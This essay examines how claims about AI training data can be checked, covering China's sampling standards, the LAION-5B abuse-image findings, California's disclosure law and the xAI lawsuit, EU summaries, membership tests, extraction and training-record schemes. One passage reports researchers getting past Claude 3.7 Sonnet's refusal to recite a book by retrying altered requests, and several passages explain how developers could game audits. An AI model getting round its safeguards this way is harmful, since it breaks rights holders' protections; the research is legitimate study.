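The question bank has to cover all 29 risks, plus gross inaccuracy and unhelpful content for sensitive services such as medical information. It needs at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. Questions chosen to provoke bad answers should produce more of them than ordinary use does, so a 10% failure rate on this test may correspond to a much lower rate in daily use. But the test could understate the failure rate if users find tricks that the question writers didn't think of.

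The test scores the model's direct output, before any separate filter the company may place between the model and its customers. This makes the test more demanding, and more useful to anyone who plans to run the model without that filter.

Developers can also train for the test. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again. It requires monthly updates to the bank for the final assessment, but it doesn't require that an outsider write the questions or that they be kept secret. A high score might mean that the model is safe in general, or that it has learned these questions.

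Providers must set up a process for repeating the assessment in-house after "important" updates, a term the standard doesn't define. The requirement partly addresses the problem of a model changing while its product name stays the same.

### Sources and records

The effect of the 5% limit on sources depends on what the developer treats as one source, which can be a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open-source dataset. Suppose 40% of the posts on a forum are bad. A developer who scraped the forum directly would have to reject it. But if the forum supplied 1% of a large open-source dataset, it would add 0.4 percentage points to that dataset's bad share, and the developer could accept the dataset, including the forum posts.

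Because the standard sets no minimum sample size, a developer could check only 20 items from a source. If 10% of the source is bad, double the limit, the developer will find at most one bad item and accept the source about 39% of the time. An assessor later reviews at least 10% of the developer's records of these decisions but is not required to repeat the sampling.

For data that the developer collected itself, the assessor samples at least 1,000 items, all of which must have a collection record, such as a time and a source. The assessor then picks 100 of these items and checks whether anyone had expressly forbidden their collection, such as through the file that websites use to turn away automated crawlers. Finding no violations in 100 items is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 3%.

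The assessor also looks at contracts for at least 10% of purchases and at licences for at least 10% of open-source datasets. As with Fairly Trained, a genuine licence doesn't show that the supplier held the rights.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's companion standard also requires each item from a website to carry its web address, and each item from an outside dataset to carry the names of the dataset and the organisation behind it. An assessor who finds a bad item can then trace it to its source and examine other items from there, which may reveal a bad forum inside an otherwise clean dataset.

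All of these checks start from files that the developer supplies. Like Fairly Trained's review, they give no evidence that the developer declared everything or that the model was trained on the declared files.

### Who carries out the assessment

Both standards are written mainly for developers to apply to themselves. The companion covers self-assessment and also allows third-party assessment. The main standard applies to service providers, and regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. Its February 2024 predecessor, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, also applied to "service providers carrying out safety assessments". A developer's own report that it passed is a first-party attestation, even though the tests come from a national standard.

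Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted the main standard. Standards bodies often rely on industry for expertise, but these developers helped to set the thresholds for tests that they must pass themselves.

Self-assessment also lets a developer resample a corpus until it passes. If 4.5% of a corpus is bad, each fresh sample has about a 7% chance of passing, so a developer who draws ten samples and reports the best one has about an even chance of a pass. To prevent this, the developer could publish a commitment to the corpus, and the regulator could then choose the random numbers that select the sample. The standard doesn't require either step.

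### Enforcement in 2026

In late April 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration opened a four-month enforcement campaign to examine whether large models had registered, how developers reviewed content and how secure their training datasets were, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reported that the first phase also targeted data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful examples in training data.

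By early July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and taken down nine open-source datasets for breaking the rules, according to the regulator's statement carried in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). In Zhejiang province, regulators ordered fixes that covered the safety of training text.

This enforcement is hard to connect to the sampling tests, because the regulator's statement doesn't identify the nine datasets or the standard, or give pass rates. Some of the enforcement concerned requirements that are much easier to check. Huawei's app store began reviewing whether AI apps had completed their filing, which can be checked against a public list. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that regulators had punished three platforms in April for missing labels on AI-made content.

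When CSET translated the final text of the State Administration for Market Regulation's main standard in May 2026, it said it was unclear whether the stricter measures could be enforced, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in Chinese AI. The campaign's results do little to settle that doubt, but they show that regulators were willing to remove datasets. A developer who expects an inspection has more reason to run the tests honestly.

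### LAION-5B and the rarest items

Some content is unacceptable however rare it is. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected were links to child abuse imagery. Outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them.

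The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 would include any of them is roughly 4,000 × 3,226 ÷ 5.85 billion, or 0.2%. For a 95% chance of including one, an assessor would need to draw about 5.4 million entries. Reviewing them at five seconds an image would take one person about 940 eight-hour days.

The Chinese machine check would cover a tenth of the index, about 585 million entries, including around 323 of the suspected ones. Even if a classifier caught all 323, they wouldn't affect the result, because a 98% pass mark allows 11.7 million bad items in that sample. The separate filtering rule would still require a developer who found the images to remove them.

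Thiel found them through a targeted search rather than random sampling. He narrowed the search to images that LAION's own software had scored as likely to be unsafe, then had the links checked with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares images with lists of known abuse material. Child-protection organisations and law-enforcement agencies build such lists from images that people have already identified.

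PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, which stays similar when the picture looks similar, so it can match a known picture that has been resized. An ordinary hash would miss it. The software shrinks the image, turns it grey, divides it into a grid and records how the shading changes in each part. It then compares the resulting numbers with those on the list and counts a small enough difference as a match. Nobody has to look at the picture, which matters when viewing or keeping it may be a crime.

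Thiel searched the rest of the index for images similar to the confirmed matches and used classifiers to find further candidates. Outside organisations then verified some of these candidates, so the 3,226 included images that were not on any list when he began.

Matching alone cannot find those. It also misses heavily altered copies of known images and cannot check images whose links no longer work. Thiel's narrowing step excluded anything that LAION's software had wrongly scored as safe. He considered his count a significant underestimate.

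LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford. These included the 1,008 confirmed links from Thiel's report. It's unclear from the totals alone how many of his other 2,218 suspected entries were also removed. The clean-up couldn't change copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on them.

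A larger sample would not have allowed LAION to certify that no abuse images remained. If a single abuse image is left in a corpus, the chance of drawing it equals the share of the corpus that the assessor examines. To have a 95% chance of drawing it, the assessor would have to examine 95% of the corpus, which for LAION-5B is more than 5.5 billion images, and would still have to recognise the image on sight.

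Sampling can support a claim that less than 5% of a declared corpus is bad, or less than 0.1%, if the sample is random and the reviewers can recognise bad items. A claim of "none" requires a check of every item, and that check can only be as complete as the list or classifier it uses. After a full check, a developer could truthfully attest that it compared every working link with certain lists on a certain date and removed every match.

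## California's disclosure law and what outsiders can test

China's tests require access to the developer's files, which authors, customers and rival firms rarely have. California has tried to help them by requiring developers to publish descriptions of their training data. The law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers must cover twelve topics, but the law doesn't require anyone to check what they write.

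The law applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. It covers both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post the documentation on their own websites before each release or substantial modification. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that retraining or fine-tuning can count as such a modification, and that the law has no exemption for small companies. The law does exempt systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity.

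Counsel Stack's *California § 3111* reproduces the statute, which asks for a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers
4. the types of data points
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
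6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers with the identities removed
9. any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used each dataset
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Several of these topics require little more than a yes or no. On the fifth, almost any developer who trains on web text can truthfully answer that some of it is under copyright, and the statute doesn't require developers to identify the works.

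The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the disclosure law leaves "high-level" undefined and contains no compliance mechanism. No officer has to sign the summary, and the developer doesn't have to keep the records behind it. Any penalties would have to come from another law. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route, and that the state's Justice Department asked for money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for a large AI company unless a court finds many violations.

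### Two disclosures

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a single page of five short paragraphs that covers all the company's systems. Anthropic's is longer and takes the topics one by one. Tyler Johnston quotes and criticises it in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, though he thinks it may be the best of its kind. The two companies' answers compare as follows (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one):

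| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Mainly the public internet and commercial data suppliers |
| Amount | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Types | Text, images, audio and audiovisual material | Text, images, human preference data, safety and adversarial data |
| Protected works | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Data "may include" material that others have rights in |
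| Collection period | From about 2018 to the present | For public data, see each model's system card |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

Goodwin (2026), another law firm, observed that neither company names a specific dataset and expected other developers to base their disclosures on these two.

An illustrator can't learn from the table whether either company used a particular drawing. A customer can't find out what went into a particular product either, because OpenAI doesn't distinguish between its systems. OpenAI's text could remain true through several generations of models without being changed.

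A few statements are specific enough to check. OpenAI says it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, but in 2020 it published GPT-3, a language model trained mostly on web text. The statement may refer only to systems released since 2022, which the law covers, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, for the dates when it collected public data. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and found no such dates.

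Johnston also ran the document through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Whether anyone at Anthropic looked at the data before publishing matters more. Anthropic wrote that its datasets may include consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in its sources, which anyone could have written without looking at the data.

His complaint that Anthropic left out its pirated books is harder to assess. The law covers only data used to train the systems it applies to. Anthropic's settlement with authors requires it to certify that it trained no deployed model on those books. If that is true, the summary may have had no reason to mention them. Outsiders learned about the pirate libraries through litigation, and neither the summary nor any test of the models would have shown what Anthropic had downloaded.

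### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

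The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming material it obtained from other people as its own secret. The objection has some moral force, but a list of public sources can be a trade secret if it took work to compile and competitors don't have it. xAI says in its appeal that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

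Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case proceeds. PPC Land (2026) reported that xAI had to show it was likely to win to get a preliminary injunction, and that on its trade-secret claim it had not described the secrets in enough detail. The judge complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

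The free-speech argument got further. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give people information about a product they might use. He therefore applied an intermediate standard of review, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. xAI had doubted that the disclosures would be of any value to consumers, but Bernal said it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use them, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

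OpenAI's summary would not answer that person's question. Developers who publish vague summaries are, perhaps unintentionally, supplying evidence that could help xAI later in the case. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and said evidence might show that high-level summaries have limited use for important consumer decisions.

The judge thought the law's list of topics compensated for the vagueness of the phrase "high-level summary". xAI had objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but he noted that the company used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

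xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took California's side. Its brief, summarised in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should review laws requiring accurate commercial information more leniently, since such information helps users to choose.

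The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. It had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, but developers must still publish their summaries. xAI has posted one that names broad groups of sources, much as OpenAI's does.

California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to reveal. This is probably their safest position in court, but if they win on it, summaries like OpenAI's will be harder to challenge and outsiders will have few specific statements to test.

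### The European summary

The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure than California's law. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Providers must fill in a standard form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

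According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider has to list on the form the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper could look for its own site on such a list, but an illustrator's small personal website probably wouldn't appear, because providers don't have to list the rest of the domains.

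Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, shows how a provider can fill in the form without giving this information. In the field for domain names, it describes kinds of site, such as technical documentation and maths sites, but identifies no specific website. It adds that "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net" are included, but a large share of all web addresses end in these.

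The rest of the form gives considerably more detail than the Californian document. Anthropic names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source. It also names its own web crawler, ClaudeBot, and dates the crawling from March 2024 to July 2026. Johnston had complained that the Californian summary seemed to omit the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned. In the European form's section for other sources, Anthropic says that part of the corpus comes from "acquired physical texts".

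The two documents also differ on the size of the training data. Anthropic told Californians that it trains Claude on "billions of tokens", and told Europeans that Opus 5 learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Ten trillion is ten thousand billion, so the first figure isn't strictly false, but a reader who relied on it would greatly underestimate the amount. Comparing two statements by the same company can expose a careless answer, but it can't detect a false answer that the company gave in both places.

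ClaudeBot's behaviour offers a better check, because website owners have their own evidence. Anthropic says that, "where appropriate", the crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which site owners list pages crawlers should avoid. An owner who has told ClaudeBot to stay away can search the server's logs for visits. The logs would show that the crawler copied a page, but not that Anthropic trained on it, and Anthropic could argue that obeying the file was not appropriate in that case.

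Compliance across the industry is patchy. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries that the lab had found and scored, and 46 models for which it found none. It reports that vague and incomplete answers limit the summaries' use to rights holders. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out the scoring method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They can grade how informative a summary is, but have no training files to compare it with. Maynard, who also collects the summaries, complains that no official registry exists. He finds that the size bands separate small or older models from modern large ones, but are useless for finer comparisons.

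Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents from a provider and arrange access to the model, which gives it far better evidence than the public has. But nobody has to approve a summary before publication, although the same Act requires a conformity assessment for some high-risk products. The Act's preamble says the AI Office should monitor compliance without a work-by-work assessment of the training data for copyright. If a provider omits an author's novels from its summary, the author will probably have to find out by other means.

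### Membership tests

An outsider without access to the training files can still query the finished model and use a membership test, which tries to work out from the model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, gave the problem its standard form, in which the tester has one record and can send queries to the model but cannot look inside it. They trained a second model to recognise how the first one's predictions differ between records in its training data and other records. They showed that models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could leak whether a record was in the training data, including on a dataset of hospital discharges.

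A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training text. To check whether a model was trained on an article, a tester usually feeds in the article and measures the probability the model gives to each token that actually follows. If these probabilities are higher than expected for text the model wasn't trained on, the tester concludes that the article was in the training data.

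It is difficult to know how well a model would have predicted a text if it had not been trained on it. A routine press release is easy to predict either way. Articles also resemble each other, and Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often mistake items similar to the training data for the training data itself. They imagined an auditor who tells a court that a company used sensitive data unlawfully. The company could discredit the auditor by running the same test on similar records it had never used and showing how many the test flagged.

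Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. A test is convincing only if it rarely gives a positive result when the model did not train on the item. To measure this false-positive rate, a tester would need models built in exactly the same way but without the item. Outsiders cannot measure it because they don't know what else was in the training set, and couldn't afford to retrain a large model if they did.

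Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 of its articles on a chatbot and gets 300 positive results. If the test wrongly flags 1% of unseen articles, the newspaper should expect about 100 positives by chance, and 300 would be strong evidence that the chatbot was trained on some of the articles. If the test wrongly flags 3%, a chatbot trained on none of them would produce about 300 positives. The newspaper cannot tell which is the case because it doesn't know the test's error rate.

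Estimating the rate from articles the newspaper published after training ended is unreliable. The model cannot have seen those articles, but they mention newer people and events, which makes them more surprising regardless of membership. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that simple methods that never used the model, such as looking at dates in the text, separated seen from unseen items in common test collections better than the published membership tests did. High scores on those collections are therefore weak evidence that a test can detect training.

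The makers of an AI-text detector like Pangram can measure its false positives on documents people wrote before chatbots existed. Membership tests lack a comparable set of documents, because a fair comparison needs text that was not used in training but otherwise matches the disputed text.

Researchers can create that comparison on models they train themselves. Hayes and colleagues did so in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), with language models of up to a billion parameters. They trained many reference models on known samples of text, which gave their test an advantage that no outsider has against a commercial model. Even so, in practical settings the test's probability of ranking a random training text above a random unseen one stayed below 0.7, where random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

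A defender of membership tests could reply that a plaintiff in an American civil court usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, which doesn't require scientific proof. A positive test result might also help persuade a judge to order the developer to produce its files. That seems a sensible use, as long as the judge understands that nobody knows how often the test is wrong.

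### Marker texts

Zhang and colleagues describe ways around the problem. In one, authors plant random text in their work before any developer collects it.

An author could generate 1,000 random strings of 20 digits, choose one at random to publish on a web page, and keep the other 999 private. When a new model appears, the author measures the probability it assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the page, the published string has a one in 1,000 chance of having the highest probability. The author knows this false-positive rate exactly because the choice was random, and doesn't need to retrain anything or know what else was in the corpus.

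Someone dishonest could test all the strings first and then claim to have published whichever one scored best. The author can rule this out by cryptographically committing to the full list and the chosen string before the model is trained.

The same technique works with ordinary prose. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, in *STAMP Your Content* (2025), rewrote a document several times, each time with a different hidden pattern in the choice of words. They released one version, kept the others private, and compared the probabilities a model assigned to the public and private versions. In controlled training runs, the method detected four sets of test questions that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of its tokens. It can combine faint signals from every document in a collection.

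A single random string in a huge corpus is much harder to detect. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia looked for random-looking strings in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect only those that had occurred at least 90 times in its training data. An author with one web page is unlikely to reach that number, though a publisher who puts the same marker on every page might. A developer's filters may also remove the markers as junk or duplicates, and the test needs probabilities from the model that many commercial services don't reveal. Markers also can't be added to the copies of books and pictures that developers have already collected.

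### Verbatim extraction

Outsiders can test for long verbatim output without advance planning. A tester gives the model the opening of a text and sees whether it continues word for word. If a model had a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would produce 50 correct tokens in a row only about once in a quadrillion attempts (2 to the power of 50). Zhang and colleagues accept this method, called extraction, as a sound form of proof that a model was trained on a text. The passage must be long and hard to predict, since a model could complete the alphabet or a standard legal notice without having seen a particular copy. The tester also has to make sure that the model isn't looking the text up online.

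In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues gave open-weight models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 50 exactly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book.

Commercial chatbots' safeguards against reciting books can fail. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave chatbots the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 95.8% after the researchers got past its initial refusal by trying many altered versions of the request, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%.

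These results leave no serious doubt that the text of Harry Potter was in the training data of at least the first three models. The source of the text may decide a claim about rights, but the results don't show whether it came from a pirate library, a scanned paperback or fan sites that quote the book at length.

These outputs also don't contradict the companies' summaries, because how much an outsider can disprove depends on how much the developer claimed. Anthropic wrote that its data "may include" material that others have rights in, and a model that outputs nearly a whole novel is consistent with that. The same output would seriously undermine a developer's claim to use only licensed or public-domain text, as Fairly Trained requires, unless the developer could produce a licence from the publisher.

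Failing to extract a text is much weaker evidence about a model's training data than extracting it. The 4% of the book extracted from GPT-4.1 is low partly because the model refused to continue, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI trained on the rest. Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. A model can learn from a novel without memorising enough to reproduce it. Similarly, an undetected marker may have appeared in the training data too few times to leave a trace, and a negative membership test is weak evidence because even the best tests are so unreliable.

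Outside tests can sometimes prove that an item was in the training data, but they cannot prove that it was absent. An author who gets a negative result learns only that one method failed to find one work. A developer's claim that it used nothing undeclared is even harder to verify because it also covers every text that outsiders never thought to test. Checking that claim takes evidence from the training run, such as saved checkpoints, and neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish any.

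## Training Witnesses: proving which data a model was trained on

A developer that keeps records during training can give an auditor much better evidence than an outsider can get from the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the problem in terms of a prover and a verifier. The prover has trained a model and declares which dataset it used, but the declaration may be false. The verifier runs tests and accepts or rejects the declaration. With good tests, the verifier would accept almost every honest prover and reject almost every dishonest one, even one that used as much computing power as was feasible to cheat.

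The verifier could retrain the model on the declared data and compare the weights, but that would cost as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined, so they looked for tests that cost far less.

### The training transcript

In their scheme, the prover hands over a *training transcript* containing the training data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program updates the weights once. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments.

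Training normally starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A dishonest prover who could choose both would find it easier to make a false dataset fit a finished model, so Choi and colleagues remove the choice. The prover hashes every item in the dataset and computes a *seed* from the hashes. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the prover later changes even one character in a declared document, the seed, starting weights and data order all change, so the checkpoints no longer fit the declared data.

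The most direct test is *replay*. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the next segment of declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the prover used other data in that segment, the two sets of weights should differ. But replaying one segment of the GPT-2 run takes an eighteenth of the compute for the whole run, so the verifier can't do it often.

A test that needs less computation uses the fact that a model briefly over-memorises what it has just seen. The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text. As a made-up example, suppose the average loss is 3.2 both on texts the model never trains on and on the texts in segment 7 before training reaches them. At the checkpoint just after segment 7, the loss on those texts might have dropped to 3.0 while the loss on the other texts stayed near 3.2. The gap then shrinks as training continues. Choi and colleagues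 found this pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open models, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

The verifier samples 1% of the texts in each segment and checks that the gap appears at the right checkpoint. If the prover left many of those texts out of training, much of the gap will be missing. Unlike outsiders who run membership tests on a finished model, the verifier can compare the model with a copy from just before it was trained on the text.

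The checks on the seed, the data order and memorisation together use about 1.3% as much computing as the original run, if running a model on a text takes a third as much computing as training on it. Replays require additional computing.

The memorisation test works only for texts that the prover has named. If the prover secretly adds a novel, the verifier has no reason to measure the loss on it. Replay can reveal an addition if the verifier picks the right segment and the addition is large enough. Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of web text or 5% more from the code-hosting site GitHub. The weights moved unusually far during that segment, so the verifier knew to replay it, and the replay confirmed the suspicion. A modest addition in a few segments would go unnoticed, and Choi and colleagues say that their method therefore "cannot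 yet detect copyright violations".

That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to certify licensed data. Choi and colleagues also describe their tests as heuristics, with no proof that they will catch new kinds of cheating. Their caution is sensible, because other researchers had already shown that early schemes of this type could accept forged transcripts. The verifier also sees the training data, weights and code, so a company would have to trust the verifier with its most valuable secrets. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, but the method doesn't cover it, because much of the training material doesn't exist until the model produces it.

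### How often a false step escapes

Suppose an auditor checks each step of a run with probability 1%, and a check always exposes a false step, meaning one in which the developer used something other than the declared data. A single false step escapes 99% of the time. If the auditor checks each step with probability *p*, the chance that *k* false steps all escape is (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| False steps | Chance that all escape, checking 1% | Chance that all escape, checking 5% |
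| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 5% | Under 0.001% |

Whether these odds are good enough depends on how much text fits into a step. Each step of the GPT-2 experiment used 491,520 tokens. A 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens, so one step could hold four novels. Larger runs use more tokens per step, and a 2026 run by the company Gensyn used 4.7 million. At that size, a developer could put 39 undeclared novels into one step and face a 1% chance of detection.

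A pirate library of 100,000 novels would fill more than 2,500 steps of that size, and the chance that none of them would be replayed is less than one in a billion. Random replay is therefore a very good way to catch a developer who trains on a whole pirate library, but it gives little reassurance to an individual novelist.

The arithmetic also holds only if the developer can't predict which steps the auditor will check and can't repeat the audit until it passes, as it could with China's sampling tests.

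### Why honest runs disagree

Replay is hard because running the same code on different chips usually gives slightly different weights, even when no one cheats. Computers round most results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models split long sums into thousands of parts, and different models of GPU split them differently.

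Choi and colleagues deal with this by accepting a replay that is close enough to the recorded checkpoint, but small amounts of undeclared data can go undetected within that tolerance. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gensyn eliminated the tolerance. Gensyn rewrote the basic mathematical operations so that Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors all add in the same order, round in the same way and generate the same random numbers. It also kept the data in the same order regardless of how many machines shared the work.

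Donaghy and colleagues used these tools to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They published all the training data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can load a checkpoint on a home computer, replay the steps that follow it and see whether the hashes match. At 4.7 million tokens a step, the run has about 85,000 steps, which is far too many for one volunteer to replay, so they want many people to certify a few steps each.

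If volunteers reproduced every training step, they would establish the exclusion claim, that the model was trained on nothing but the declared data, which no scheme so far has been able to prove. They would show that the declared data, in the declared order, produces the published weights bit for bit. Publishing the corpus and the models, as the Common Pile's researchers did, could not establish this.

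Training this way took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary optimised software. Donaghy and colleagues used a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and their model scores worse than that one on standard tests. The developer also has to publish its training data, and a company like xAI, which went to court to avoid publishing even a summary, will not do that voluntarily.

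### How Training Witnesses works

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims to provide much of the same assurance at low cost, without requiring the developer to reveal its data. Liu and Sharma worked on the system at Microsoft Research and published it in September 2026. They were mainly worried about machine-learning research, where readers often can't tell whether a new method is better or its inventors trained on the test questions. A copyright auditor could also use the system's records.

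The developer wraps its training code in Liu and Sharma's software, which writes a record as the run proceeds. For each update of the weights, the software goes through these steps:

1. It takes a fingerprint of the current weights, and of the running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight.
2. It hashes the batch of training data.
3. It lets the update happen, then takes fingerprints of the new weights and averages.
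4. It computes a random-looking number from everything recorded so far. This number decides whether to check the update, which in the experiments happened 1% of the time.
5. For a check, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared training procedure on the declared batch, and compares the results.
6. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one with a hash.

The draw comes after the fingerprints, so the developer must commit to both the data and the result before knowing whether there will be a check. Each entry must also start from the weights the last one ended with, so the developer can't secretly train on other data between entries.

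Choi and colleagues could save only 18 checkpoints because full copies of a model are large. The weights of a 2-billion-parameter model take up about 8 gigabytes at standard precision, which is too much to store at every step. Liu and Sharma instead save a much smaller *sketch*, made up of a few weighted sums for each row in each table of weights.

The simplest sketch would record only the sum of each row of weights. Altering one weight would change the sum, and restoring it would require altering at least one more. With *l* independent sums per row, someone would have to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row to leave every sum unchanged. Any change that the sketch misses must therefore be spread over many weights, so the software is more likely to find one of them when it compares randomly chosen weights.

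The sketch also connects the record to the released model, because a verifier who downloads the final weights can compute the same sums and look for them in the record.

### Asking whether a text was used

The software hashes each training batch as a whole, which fixes its contents, and also hashes every overlapping passage of a set length within it. Someone who has a text can then hash its passages and search the record for them. A match supports a claim that the text was included in training. Because the record is supposed to cover every update, finding no match supports a claim that the text was excluded, which no test of a finished model can do.

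With a record like this, an auditor could have hashed passages from the pirated books and searched the record for the hashes to check the declaration that Anthropic's settlement with authors requires. But the developer has to create the record during training, so it doesn't help with models that already exist.

The search finds only exact passages, so it would miss a translation, a summary, or a badly scanned copy with an error in every passage. Liu and Sharma's public website, where researchers can post their records, stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact format that can produce false matches but never misses a real one. On that site, "not found" is therefore more reliable than "found".

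What a verifier can establish depends on what the developer discloses:

| Setting | What the verifier has | What the record can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open training | The model, the training data and the procedure | The model learned from the declared data, and a given test set stayed out |
| Open weight | The final model and the test set | A given test set stayed out |
| Online access | The model's answers | Neither |

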